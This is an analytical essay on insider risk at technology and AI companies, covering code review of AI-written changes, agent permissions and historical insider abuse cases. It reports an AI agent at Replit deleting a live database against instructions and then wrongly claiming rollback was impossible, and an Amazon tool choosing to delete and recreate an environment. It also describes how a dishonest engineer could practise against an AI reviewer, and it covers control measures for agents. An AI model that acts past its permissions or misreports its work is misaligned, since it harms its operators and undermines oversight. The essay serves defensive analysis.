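Peer review took little effort when people wrote the code. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and the trend extends well beyond them. DX (2026), which measures software teams' productivity, found that AI wrote more than half of the code its customers merged into the main versions of their software. The average change had grown from 42 to 72 lines. DX warns that larger changes are harder to review and more likely to be approved without proper scrutiny.

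Suppose a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour and the engineers on a team share the reviewing equally. The line counts below are DX's, and the other figures are invented.

| | Changes per engineer per week | Lines per change | Hours of reading per engineer per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 42 | 2.1 |
| Larger changes | 10 | 72 | 3.6 |
| Larger changes, twice as many | 20 | 72 | 7.2 |
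| Larger changes, five times as many | 50 | 72 | 18 |

In the last row, engineers spend almost half the week reading. They will not do this for long, and if a rule requires it, they will approve changes without reading them. Some of the shift from writing code to checking it has already happened. Baolin and Harvey report in *Balancing AI tensions* that engineers often use the time they save writing code to check it instead. DORA's 2025 research found that without strong automated testing and fast feedback, a larger volume of changes makes software less stable (Google Cloud, 2025).

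Amazon's online shop had several serious outages in March 2026, one of which stopped customers from checking out for six hours, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. The Decoder reported that Amazon responded by requiring a senior engineer to approve all AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff. This rule gives more review work to senior engineers, who have the least time for it.

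AI-written code may not have caused the outages. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, and that somebody deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon says that only one incident involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki, so reading every line of AI-written code would not have prevented it.

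It would be better for reviewers to spend more of their time on the changes that could do the most harm. DORA lists treating all changes alike as a common mistake. An AI company could require a person to read every change to system prompts, safety filters, permissions, logging, the release system and the code that guards the weights. If those made up 2 percent of changes, the 18 hours in the table would fall to about 22 minutes. Most prompt edits are also short and in plain English, so AI has not made them harder to read.

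An insider would try to put the harmful code somewhere off the list. Automated tests and AI reviewers would have to cover the other 98 percent, and the list would need regular revision as engineers found new routes to sensitive systems. Still, human reviewers can keep up where review matters most for insider threats, provided the company does not require human review everywhere.

### One employee and two agents

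When an engineer approves a change made by their own agent, two accounts are involved but only one person. The same can be true when a second agent approves the change, so the amount of protection left depends on who controls the reviewer.

| Who approves the agent's change | What a dishonest engineer has to get past |
|---|---|
| The engineer who gave the instruction | Nothing |
| A second agent that follows the same engineer's instructions | Nothing |
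| An agent that the company runs and the engineer cannot instruct | The agent |
| A colleague who relies on an agent's summary | The agent, and any questions the colleague asks |
| A colleague who reads the change | The colleague |

An independent reviewing agent is useful because it reads every line, does not get tired, and faces no retaliation from the author's manager. If the agent and a human reviewer each miss 30 percent of bad changes, and their misses are independent, only 9 percent get past both. Two agents built on the same model are likely to miss the same things, so a second one may add very little.

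A dishonest engineer who can use the reviewing model elsewhere in the company can also practise on it. At the same 30 percent miss rate, ten independent attempts give a 97 percent chance that at least one version passes. Those attempts would not appear in the review record, but someone could find them by checking a log of internal model use, if the company kept one.

An AI agent's approval should not count as approval by a second person. For routine code, a company may decide that a good AI reviewer and a fast rollback are enough, and accept that one employee can make such a change without another person's approval. It should at least be open about that choice, for example by saying how many of the reviewers are people when it tells a regulator that "two reviewers approve every change".

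### Replit and AWS

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. By Lemkin's account, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies, despite repeated instructions to change nothing without permission. The agent then wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began separating test databases from live ones automatically.

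The damage was repaired quickly, as supporters of broad access would hope, but only because Lemkin did not believe the agent that had caused it. The agent had been told to change nothing, but no technical control enforced that instruction. A read-only login to the live database would have blocked the deletion.

Amazon's cloud business had a similar problem in December 2025. According to a Financial Times report summarised by The Standard, engineers let Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, make some changes, and the tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours.

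Amazon blames user error, not AI. It says someone misconfigured a role, which could have led to the same result with any tool or with none. By its account, the interruption was brief and affected one service, for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. Amazon also calls the newspaper's claim that a second incident affected AWS "entirely false".

Amazon employees told the Financial Times, in a report reposted as *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers involved did not need a second person's approval, which would normally have been required. Amazon replied that its Kiro tool requests authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

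Amazon's explanation is plausible, and it strengthens the case against broad access. If anyone with that role could have deleted the environment by hand, the role was too powerful for a person as well. Amazon later added safeguards that included mandatory peer review for production access, rather than relying on faster repair alone.

Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. But an agent that makes mistakes at the same rate as a person but takes 100 times as many actions will make 100 times as many mistakes. A cautious engineer's permissions may therefore be too risky to give to that engineer's agent.

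A company also can't assume that its repairs will be fast. In DORA's 2019 survey, only 40 percent of respondents tested disaster recovery on their production systems at least once a year. A company that wants to rely on quick repair instead of approvals should be able to show how long its last few recoveries took.

### Who answers for an agent

If an agent uses an employee's login, the log shows the employee's name no matter which of them acted. An honest employee may get the blame for something the agent did unprompted. A dishonest employee can also use the agent as an excuse. The engineer who added Northmere Bank to the prompt could say that an agent had copied it from an old test file, and investigators might be unable to prove otherwise.

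In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive proposed treating advanced models much like powerful employees. Nadella (2026), in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, argues that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised, whether or not it is malicious. Companies already manage this risk by establishing who employees are, limiting their privileges and logging what they do. Nadella wants the same measures for models, with access controlled from outside the model.

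Nadella's seven principles include that no model should be solely responsible for checking its own work, and that every meaningful action should leave a human-readable record that nobody can alter. An authorised person should also always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, identifies this as the emergency brake. Nadella also warns that using one opaque model to watch another may produce "nested black boxes". Microsoft sells identity and permission management software, so it would profit if companies took this advice, but the advice follows ordinary security practice.

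In November, Nadella told an audience in Sydney that every agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail (Neely, 2026, *Treat your AI models as insider risk*). If each agent has its own identity, the log can show which agent acted, who started it and what task it had. The company can also give an agent less access than its user has. For example, an engineer who is allowed to edit the live prompt in an emergency could have an agent draft the edit, but the agent's own login would not let it make the change.

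Giving an agent a separate identity does not make it accountable, since a company cannot discipline or sue it. People must remain responsible, and there may be several of them. The person who sets the task should answer for the instruction, the approver for the approval, and whoever configured the role for the permissions it granted. Amazon's phrase "user error" does not separate these responsibilities in the Kiro case, although the engineer who used the role may not have been the person who misconfigured it.

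Existing rules on insiders often leave out AI agents. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, examined US government policies and found that most refer to "a person" or to "personnel". An agency could comply fully with such a policy and never check what an AI agent with access to classified files was doing. An AI company that wrote its insider rules for employees and contractors could have the same gap. It could start to close the gap by listing every agent that can change production or read user data, and the person responsible for each.

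## How insiders at technology firms have misused their access

How much an AI company should do about dishonest staff depends partly on how common they are and how much harm they cause. People who favour broad access expect abuse to be rare and mostly repairable, but those who want staff monitored suspect that companies never find out about most of it. Older technology firms have faced the problem for longer, and court papers, regulators and the firms themselves have described some cases in detail.

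### Snooping

In 2010 Google fired a site reliability engineer for looking into the accounts of teenagers he had met through a technology group. Site reliability engineers keep a service running and often need wide access to do it. Gawker, which broke the story, reported that he had looked at the accounts of at least four minors and that Google acted after receiving complaints.

Google dismissed 80 people between 2018 and 2020 for misusing its tools or data, 36 of them in 2020, according to an internal document that Motherboard described in 2021. Most of the allegations in 2020 were about mishandling confidential information, and Google said the cases mostly concerned company secrets. Google has not published how many people it caught reading users' data, but the number must be smaller than 80.

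Staff at Uber had a tool called "God View", a live map of the company's cars and the customers using them. In November 2014 BuzzFeed News reported that the head of Uber's New York office had used it to track a BuzzFeed reporter on her way to meet him, and had told her so. Uber replied that it had a strict policy against looking at riders' data without a business reason.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in 2017 that Uber had done little to enforce that policy. Uber built an automated system to monitor staff access in December 2014, but the system could not handle thousands of employees, and the company stopped using it after about eight months. For roughly the next six months, Uber monitored access only to the accounts of prominent insiders, such as executives. It settled the case by agreeing to 20 years of privacy audits.

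The fullest public account of snooping concerns Ring, a home camera company that Amazon bought in 2018. Until September 2017, every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could watch any customer's videos, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023). Until July 2017, they could also download and share the videos freely. Many customers had put the cameras in bedrooms and nurseries.

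Between June and August 2017, one Ring employee watched thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 women, often for an hour or more a day. He looked for cameras with names like "Master Bedroom". None of Ring's systems flagged this, but a colleague noticed and told her supervisor, who at first replied that it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts. The supervisor took the report seriously only after seeing that the man watched only "pretty girls". Ring then checked part of his activity and dismissed him.

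Ring tightened access in September 2017, but only for customer service agents. In January 2018, another employee used a colleague's email address to find her camera and watch her recordings. The next month a contractor created an unauthorised way into Ring's services, and in May an employee gave her ex-husband information about a customer's videos. In 2020 a whistleblower reported that a former employee had given people Ring cameras, watched them through the devices for a year and a half, and kept copies of the videos after leaving the company. Since February 2019, most staff have needed a customer's consent to view private videos.

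CBS News' *Amazon's Ring gave employees "unfettered" access to customer videos, FTC alleges* reports that Amazon settled for $5.8 million and denied breaking the law, so no court tested the allegations. If they are accurate, Ring relied almost entirely on trust. Its handbook forbade misuse of data and staff signed an agreement not to misuse it, but nobody received any privacy training before May 2018. The FTC attributes the discovery of each of these cases of misuse to reports by colleagues, and concludes that Ring has no idea how many other cases there were.

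### Espionage

In November 2019 US prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees with acting for Saudi Arabia. One of them, Ali Alzabarah, had joined in August 2013 as a site reliability engineer. Between 21 May and 18 November 2015 he looked up the data of more than 6,000 users without authorisation, according to the criminal complaint quoted in WNYC's *2 Former Twitter Employees Charged With Spying For Saudi Arabia*. Those users included well-known critics of the Saudi government, such as the dissident Omar Abdulaziz, who later became close to the murdered journalist Jamal Khashoggi.

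The Saudi police had already sent Twitter emergency requests for information on at least 33 of those usernames. A government that can formally request data may still prefer to use an insider, because it does not have to give the insider a legal reason and the insider can look up people the government would rather not name in a request.

Alzabarah opened about 33 users' accounts a day on average for six months. His job gave him no reason to open any of them, so an alert on unusual lookups should have caught him. Instead, Western intelligence officials warned Twitter about him in late 2015, The New York Times reported in 2018. The company put him on leave, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. Prosecutors believed he was still there when they announced the charges, according to Axios' *Former Twitter employees charged with spying on behalf of Saudi Arabia* (2019).

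The other employee, Ahmad Abouammo, managed Twitter's relations with media figures in the Middle East. The spying charge against him concerned only three users, too few for any alert based on volume to have detected. A Saudi official paid him $300,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *High court sides with ex-Twitter employee who gave Saudi Arabia secrets* (2026).

A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022, and the judge sentenced him to more than three years in prison. According to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee’s Saudi Spying Case* (2025), an appeal court upheld the conviction but ordered the judge to reconsider the sentence. In June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned one part, his conviction for giving the FBI a false invoice, because he had written the invoice at home in Seattle and prosecutors should not have charged him in California. The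 ruling concerned the place of the trial and cast no doubt on whether he had sold the information.

### Sabotage

Sudhish Ramesh worked on Cisco's platform team until he resigned in April 2018. The job gave him access to the rented Amazon servers that ran Webex Teams, Cisco's software for video meetings and messages. On 24 September, five months after leaving, he used an Amazon access key to get back in and ran code that deleted 456 virtual machines, according to ITPro's *Former Cisco engineer gets 2-year prison sentence for Webex hack*.

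Ramesh's damage to Cisco's network shut down more than 16,000 Webex Teams accounts, some for as long as two weeks, though he took no customer data. The Justice Department's *San Jose Man Sentenced To Two Years Imprisonment For Damaging Cisco’s Network* puts the cost at about $1.4 million in employees' time and more than $1 million in refunds. Ramesh pleaded guilty to causing the damage recklessly and was sentenced in December 2020 to two years in prison and a $15,000 fine.

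The second case involved twin brothers, Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, who worked for Opexus, a contractor that supplied software to more than 45 US federal agencies. Both had gone to prison in 2015 for computer crimes. In February 2025 Opexus called to dismiss them because of that history, and Muneeb began deleting government databases during the call, according to Bloomberg's reporting as summarised in Axios' *Virginia brothers arrested for allegedly tampering with government databases* (2025).

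Prosecutors say he deleted about 96 databases, including a live one belonging to the Department of Homeland Security. The Record reports that a minute after deleting that one, he asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. Prosecutors also accused him of copying more than 1,800 files from the agency that handles workplace discrimination complaints.

Some agencies permanently lost every public-records request they received between 14 and 18 February, which would be consistent with their last backup being on the 14th. Another agency lost a month of requests. Even a fast repair can recover only the data saved in the last good backup, and an insider with broad enough access can delete the backups too.

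Muneeb pleaded guilty in April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. A jury convicted Sohaib the following month on charges related to the deletions. The Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter* lists a sentencing hearing for 16 December 2026.

### Bribery

Coinbase, a large American cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed on 15 May 2025 that criminals had bribed some of its overseas customer support agents to copy customers' details. They wanted to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over their money, and they also demanded $20 million from the company to keep quiet. Coinbase refused, offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction, and estimated that the incident would cost it between $180 million and $400 million, according to Fortune (2025).

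The company told Maine's attorney general that 69,461 people were affected. Its own estimate works out to between $2,600 and $5,800 per person. The data included parts of Social Security numbers and, for some customers, scans of identity documents.

Coinbase had outsourced the work to TaskUs, whose agents in the Indian city of Indore typically earned $500 to $700 a month, according to teiss' *Bribery scheme at Indian call center*. The ransom demand therefore equaled the yearly earnings of at least 2,400 such agents. A criminal who hopes to get even a small part of that sum can afford to offer an agent several years' pay.

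Accounts differ on when Coinbase discovered the breach. The Maine filing dates the breach to December 2024 and its discovery to May 2025, according to LexisNexis, but Bitdefender reports that Coinbase's security staff noticed suspicious activity in January. Both accounts may be right if the company saw something odd in January but learned the scale of the breach only when the criminals wrote to it. TaskUs dismissed two employees and closed the whole 226-person support unit, according to *Coinbase Data Breach Leads to Support Agent's Arrest in India* in Today's General Counsel. Indian police arrested a former support agent in December 2025.

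Blackmail can achieve the same thing as a bribe. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* cites data from NetClean, a company that looks for illegal and extreme material on work computers. Across almost 270,000 machines, about one employee in 500 had opened something that a blackmailer could use, which would be about ten people at a firm with 5,000 staff. Neither company says how many of the employees in the data have faced blackmail attempts.

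### Twitter, 2009 to 2022

In 2010 the FTC alleged that almost all of Twitter's employees had been able to take administrative control of the service. It said this had helped an intruder who guessed one employee's password in 2009 to post from other people's accounts, including Barack Obama's. Twitter settled and promised to run a proper security programme, with independent assessments every other year for a decade. Alzabarah's six months of lookups took place while the settlement order was in force.

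On 2 November 2017, President Donald Trump's Twitter account disappeared for 11 minutes. Twitter first blamed human error, then said that a customer support worker had deactivated it on their last day. The worker, a contractor, later told TechCrunch that somebody had reported the account, that he had started the deactivation before leaving the building, and that he had not expected it to take effect. If his version is right, the episode was closer to carelessness than to sabotage. Twitter said it had added safeguards.

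This incident is the best recorded example in support of relying on quick repair. But an insider could use the same kind of tool to give someone else control of an account, and a false statement posted from a president's account can do damage in less than 11 minutes.

In July 2020, outsiders gained access to those tools. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated because some of the victims were cryptocurrency firms. It found that the attackers had called Twitter employees, pretended to be from the IT department, and sent them to a fake login page. The first employees they tricked could not change accounts, so the attackers used those logins to read about the company's internal procedures and find out which employees could. They then targeted those employees.

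On 15 July the attackers used Twitter's support tools to take over the accounts of Obama, Joe Biden, Elon Musk, Apple and others, and asked the public to send them bitcoin. By Twitter's count they targeted 130 accounts. They posted from 45, read the private messages of 36 and downloaded the full data of seven. To stop them, Twitter had to prevent many of its verified users from posting for several hours. The fraud brought in about $118,000, which is very little given that the attackers could have posted anything in the name of a presidential candidate. The leader, a 17-year-old in Florida, accepted a sentence of three years in a juvenile facility.

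None of the employees whose logins the attackers used was dishonest. The attack was so damaging because so many people had powerful logins to steal. Two former employees told Reuters that more than 1,000 staff and contractors had access to the tools earlier that year. Twitter had also been without a chief information security officer since the previous December.

After the attack, Twitter hired Peiter Zatko, a well-known security researcher, as its head of security. It dismissed him in January 2022, and that summer he sent a complaint to US regulators alleging that about half of the company's roughly 7,000 full-time employees had access to live systems and users' data. Twitter had no proper test or staging environment, so engineers built and tested software in production, using real data.

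According to the complaint, Zatko tried to seal off production on 6 January 2021, during the attack on the US Capitol, because he feared that an employee who sympathised with the rioters might damage the service. He learned that nobody could do it. All the engineers had access of some kind, and no log recorded who had gone in or what they had done.

If he was right, and each of the 3,500 people had the same 0.1 percent yearly chance of abuse used earlier for a company with 200 such people, the chance of at least one abuse a year would be 97 percent.

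Twitter's chief executive, Parag Agrawal, called the complaint a false narrative full of inaccuracies and said the company had dismissed Zatko for poor performance. Twitter also told CNN that its engineering and product staff could enter production only for a specific business reason, and that other departments, such as sales and support, had no access. Changes to the live product had to pass a review first.

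These accounts conflict less than they sound. Engineering and product staff could easily make up half of a software company, and an engineer who tests software in production has a business reason for access. A company can also review every release and still let engineers experiment on live data beforehand. The accounts do disagree about how hard it was to get access and whether anyone could have reconstructed what people did with it.

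Zatko may have been angry about being dismissed, and Twitter had reason to play the problem down because it was in a lawsuit with Musk over the sale of the company. The earlier incidents make Zatko's version more believable, and so does a later claim by a second former employee. In January 2023 The Washington Post reported that this person had told the authorities that engineers could still switch on a feature, once called "GodMode", that let them post from any account.

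### What the statistics count

Verizon publishes the largest regular collection of data breaches. Its 2026 report covers 22,625 breaches from the year to October 2025 and classes 766 of them, or 3.4 percent, as "privilege misuse", the deliberate use of legitimate access for improper ends. The *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) gives the share as 3 percent, down from 7 percent in the 2025 edition and 8 percent in 2024.

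The share of breaches involving misuse fell mostly because Verizon's collection included more breaches of other kinds. The 2025 edition covered 12,195 breaches, of which 7 percent, or about 850, were misuse cases. The number of misuse cases fell by roughly a tenth while the total number of breaches nearly doubled. Verizon adds that some of the change reflects which organisations supplied data and how good they are at spotting dishonest staff.

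Most of these cases were less serious than the word "misuse" suggests. Among those with a known motive, 60 percent were for convenience, such as an employee emailing work files home. A third were for money, and spying and grudges accounted for 4 percent each. If that split held for all 766, only about 300 breaches, or 1.4 percent of the total, would involve anyone like the people described above.

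However, Verizon counts an event as a breach only if someone discloses data to a person who should not have it. Ramesh's deletions and the 11-minute deactivation of Trump's account would be incidents but not breaches. The 2020 takeover would probably count as an outside attack. An engineer who made an assistant recommend Northmere Bank would disclose no data, so the breach figures would miss it.

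Nobody can turn these shares into a rate either, because insiders try to hide their breaches, while outsiders who use ransomware, which locks up a victim's files until it pays, make sure that the victim knows. Suppose that insiders are behind 10 percent of breaches, but Verizon learns of only 20 percent of theirs, compared with 60 percent of everyone else's. The reported share would be 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.54), or 3.6 percent, very close to the actual figure in the 2026 report. A true share of 3.4 percent would produce almost the same figure if Verizon learned of both kinds of breach equally often.

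Verizon attributes 100 percent of more than 7,000 breaches at small and medium-sized businesses to outsiders, after rounding. In public administration, insiders were involved in 44 percent of breaches, counting mistakes as well as misuse. Much of this gap probably comes from differences in detection and reporting, rather than in how careless or dishonest the staff are. Governments have stricter reporting rules, and a small firm may find out about a breach only when a criminal demands money.

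Calculating a rate of misuse also requires the number of people who could have misused their access, which hardly any company publishes. As a crude estimate, dividing Google's 36 dismissals by the roughly 135,000 people its parent company employed at the end of 2020 gives 0.027 percent a year, about a quarter of the 0.1 percent in the earlier illustration. At that rate, a company with 200 people who can change production would have a 5 percent chance of at least one abuse a year, compared with 18 percent at the 0.1 percent rate.

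The 36 people are only those Google caught and dismissed, and most had mishandled documents rather than tampered with anything. Many of the 135,000 employees had no privileged access, so the rate among those who did would be higher. The estimate could be several times too high or too low. The cases at Ring show how wide the uncertainty can get. The FTC described five, all of which came to light because somebody spoke up. If colleagues report half of such cases, there were probably about ten in all, and if they report one in 50, about 250.

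CERT, a security research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and the US Secret Service examined 49 cases of insider sabotage from 1996 to 2002. They found that 59 percent of the saboteurs had left the organisation by the time they attacked, and fewer than half still had authorised access. Most wanted revenge, and 86 percent had held technical jobs. In a 2012 study of 80 fraud cases in finance, CERT found that the average fraud ran for 32 months before anyone detected it.

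Both studies drew on investigated cases, so neither can show how many people commit sabotage or fraud. The first probably also overstates the share of former employees, because they tend to do crude, obvious damage, while current employees can do subtle damage that looks like a fault. The 32-month average excludes frauds that nobody has found yet, so the real average may be longer.

Surveys by security companies give much more alarming figures. The Ponemon Institute's 2025 study put the average yearly cost of insider incidents at $17.4 million per organisation. DTEX, which sells software for monitoring employees, paid for the study. It covered only organisations that had already had at least one serious incident, and it included carelessness and stolen logins as well as malice. The figure may be a fair guide to what incidents cost the large companies that have them, but it doesn't show how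 many companies do.

### Former staff, contractors and support tools

| Case | Who used the access | What they used | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2010 | Engineer | Users' accounts | Complaints |
| Uber, 2014 | Manager | Live map of riders | He told the victim |
| Twitter, 2015 | Engineer | Users' data | Reportedly, a warning from intelligence officials |
| Ring, 2017 | Employee | Customers' videos | A colleague |
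| Twitter, 2017 | Contractor on his last day | Support tool | The account vanished |
| Cisco, 2018 | Former engineer | Cloud access key | The service failed |
| Twitter, 2020 | Outsiders with staff logins | Support tool | Public posts |
| Opexus, 2025 | Employee during dismissal | Live databases | Databases vanished |
| Coinbase, 2024–25 | Bribed support agents | Customer records | Suspicious activity, then a ransom demand |

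The company's own monitoring seems to have played a part in only one of these nine cases. The table is weak evidence of how often monitoring works, though, because a company that catches someone early can dismiss them quietly before much harm occurs, without a court case or press coverage. Most of Google's 80 dismissals would have stayed unknown without a leaked document. The table is better evidence that these firms were not watching, and that others should not assume they would notice misuse.

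The evidence is clearest for people who are leaving. Three of the nine cases happened on or after somebody's last day, and the CERT study found a similar pattern for sabotage. Someone who has left needs no access, so the company loses nothing by withdrawing it. The difficulty is finding every key and login, including any that the person created for a script. The Opexus case also shows that a company should withdraw an employee's access before telling them they are dismissed. Verizon recommends reviewing the recent activity of anyone with sensitive access who resigns or is dismissed, and says this simple check has caught numerous breaches.

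The evidence on contractors is more ambiguous. They appear often in the record, but companies also employ many of them, and nobody has published the numbers needed to compare them with permanent staff. TaskUs dismissed two people from a unit of 226, or 0.9 percent, nine times the yearly rate assumed earlier. But that unit is known only because criminals succeeded there, so its rate probably overstates the general risk.

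A stronger argument is that companies know less about their contractors. Another firm hires, vets and pays them, and may have little reason to report its own failures. Companies also know less about people they hire remotely, whether as contractors or employees. Verizon estimates that North Korean IT workers have used about 15,000 possibly stolen identities to get remote jobs, with each worker using three to five. That suggests a few thousand people. Most seem to want the salary, and Verizon could not substantiate claims that they also pass access to state hackers. Researchers have, however, found them applying for jobs in AI.

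Support tools are easy to overlook because they change accounts rather than code. Reviewing every line of software Twitter released would not have prevented it from losing control of 130 accounts in 2020. The staff who need these tools all day also tend to be junior and poorly paid. A support agent has to open the records of a customer who asks for help, but the FTC pointed out that Ring's agents could also open those of thousands of customers who had not.

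An alert on the number of records each support agent opens becomes less effective as the criminals recruit more agents. If two agents had copied all 69,461 Coinbase records over 100 working days, each would have opened about 350 a day, far more customers than one person could help. With 20 agents, each would have opened about 35 a day, which could pass for ordinary work.

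## What has happened at AI companies, and which controls would have mattered

AI companies have a much shorter record of insider misuse than older technology firms, and the evidence is thinner. Only one of the cases below has gone through a criminal trial. For several of the others, the fullest account comes from the company involved, which has an interest in how the incident is presented.

### Two edits to Grok's prompt

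xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok, a chatbot that also replies to posts on Musk's social network, X. In February 2025, users found a line in Grok's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added the line in the belief that it would help, without asking anyone, according to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. He said Musk had no part in it.

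xAI removed the line once users complained. Babuschkin said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. He also thought the episode showed the system working, because xAI let users read Grok's prompt and they had caught the problem.

The open prompt helped only after the line had gone live. If a colleague had been required to approve the line first, they could have asked why Grok should ignore criticism of the company's owner, as users later did. If Babuschkin's account is right, a well-meaning employee had too much access. Nobody outside xAI can check his account, because the company did not name the employee or say how long the line was live.

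The second edit came less than three months later, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, when somebody changed the prompt for the Grok bot on X. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. VentureBeat reported that it did so even when asked why business software is hard to replace.

xAI said the next day that the edit had told Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic, and that whoever made it had got around the company's review process for prompt changes. It had by then reversed the edit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). Its statement did not say when, so the edit was live for some hours at least and less than two days. xAI promised three remedies:

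- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where anyone could comment on each change.
- It would add checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review.
- A team would watch Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems that automated systems missed.

The second remedy is odd because the review process was already supposed to ensure this. Either xAI had not started enforcing review after the February edit, or it had enforced it in a way that somebody could still bypass. In both cases, some people could evidently still change the live prompt without review.

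xAI's explanation left a good deal out. It did not say who made the edit, what the new text was or how it got past review. VentureBeat considered a political stunt, a disgruntled employee and a failed experiment all possible. Musk had himself promoted similar claims about South Africa, and the edit came days after the Trump administration resettled a group of white South Africans in the United States. This made people suspicious, but it is not evidence that Musk was involved.

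The phrase "rogue employee", which many people remember from the incident, comes from a joking reply by Grok, not from xAI's statement. A chatbot has no independent information about who edited its prompt. xAI implied that an employee was responsible when it promised to stop employees from making unreviewed changes, but it never said whether that person acted alone or on instructions.

### The July update

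xAI's remedies had a public test less than eight weeks later. Late on 7 July 2025, the company updated some of the code behind the Grok bot, and the next day Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In its apology, xAI blamed the update and did not accuse any employee of acting without permission. It said the new code had brought back a set of old instructions. These told Grok, among other things, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not to worry about offending people who were politically correct. When users wrote extremist posts, Grok answered in kind.

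An approved change may also have contributed. Shortly before the update, xAI had added a line to the published prompt saying that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It deleted the line on 8 July. Since xAI blamed the old instructions, outsiders can't tell how much this line mattered.

xAI said the update was live for 16 hours and that staff noticed the bad answers on the morning of 8 July. That is a poor result for a company that had promised to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The monitoring team may not have been in place yet, or it may have lacked the authority to switch the bot off. xAI did not say which.

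xAI was still publishing its prompts then, which let outsiders see the "politically incorrect" line appear and disappear. Publication was less useful for finding what xAI said was the main cause, because readers of the published prompt cannot see what other code adds to it. The July incident did not really test the new checks on prompt edits, since xAI did not say that anyone had skipped a review. The company does not appear to have said since whether the checks and the monitoring team still exist.

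A staged rollout would have been more useful in July than in either of the earlier cases. Suppose the bot writes 100,000 replies a day and the update makes one in 100 of them plainly offensive. Using the update for 1 percent of replies for one day would produce 1,000 replies, about ten of them offensive. If each offensive reply has a 50 percent chance of being reported, the chance of at least one report is over 99 percent. Praise for Hitler would not have improved the measurements, whereas test users had rated GPT-4o's flattery highly.

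### Sabotage at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with a research team's training runs. The company later said that the intern had written and altered code to attack the runs in June and July, out of anger at how the team shared its computing resources.

Posts on Chinese social media claimed that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims seriously exaggerated and said the intern had not affected its commercial products or its large language models.

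An anonymous web page, apparently by people who knew the team, alleged that the intern had hidden code in saved model files that would run when colleagues loaded them, and had made training jobs stop or slow down at random. It also alleged that he attended the meetings where the team tried to work out what was wrong. ByteDance has not confirmed these details. If true, they help explain how the sabotage could go on for weeks. Training runs often fail for innocent reasons, so engineers tend to look for a bug before they suspect a colleague.

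In November 2024 ByteDance sued the intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology. Press reports said he had denied responsibility and blamed someone else. No judgment appears to be public, so the accusation remains unproven.

The team was training models and had no users yet, so read-only production would not have protected it. Measures that guard training are more relevant, such as signing saved model files so that a program refuses to load an altered one. A log of who changed the shared code would also have helped, provided the intern could not edit it.

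### A thousand files from Google

Google has published more detail about its production controls than any other AI company, but those controls did not stop Linwei Ding from taking company documents. Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres, so he had good reason to read many of the documents he took.

From May 2022, a Google engineer uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account for about a year. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files covered Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted the contents of source files into the Notes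 app on his company laptop and converted the notes to PDFs before uploading them, which helped him avoid detection.

A thousand files in a year is about four per working day, which is unlikely to trigger an alert based on volume. Limits on outgoing data would not have helped much either. The trial evidence ran to more than 2,000 pages, or roughly 6 megabytes as plain text. Copying that much would take about 15 hours at 400 kilobytes an hour, one of the limits RAND suggests for protecting weights.

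While employed at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan, which proposed to train large AI models. In December 2023, Google's monitoring detected him uploading more files from China to a second personal account. According to the indictment, he told a Google investigator that he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement saying he had deleted the files. Google did not yet know about the earlier uploads.

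That month he also downloaded the stolen files from his personal account to his own computer, then resigned. Google learned only after he resigned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then cut off his access, searched its records of his network activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023.

Google had an alert about the right person and the records it needed to investigate him, but it accepted his explanation for about three weeks. Searching his past uploads on the day he gave that explanation would have taken little effort. The search would not have prevented the theft, because most of the files had left the company by the spring, but Google would have known about the theft before he resigned.

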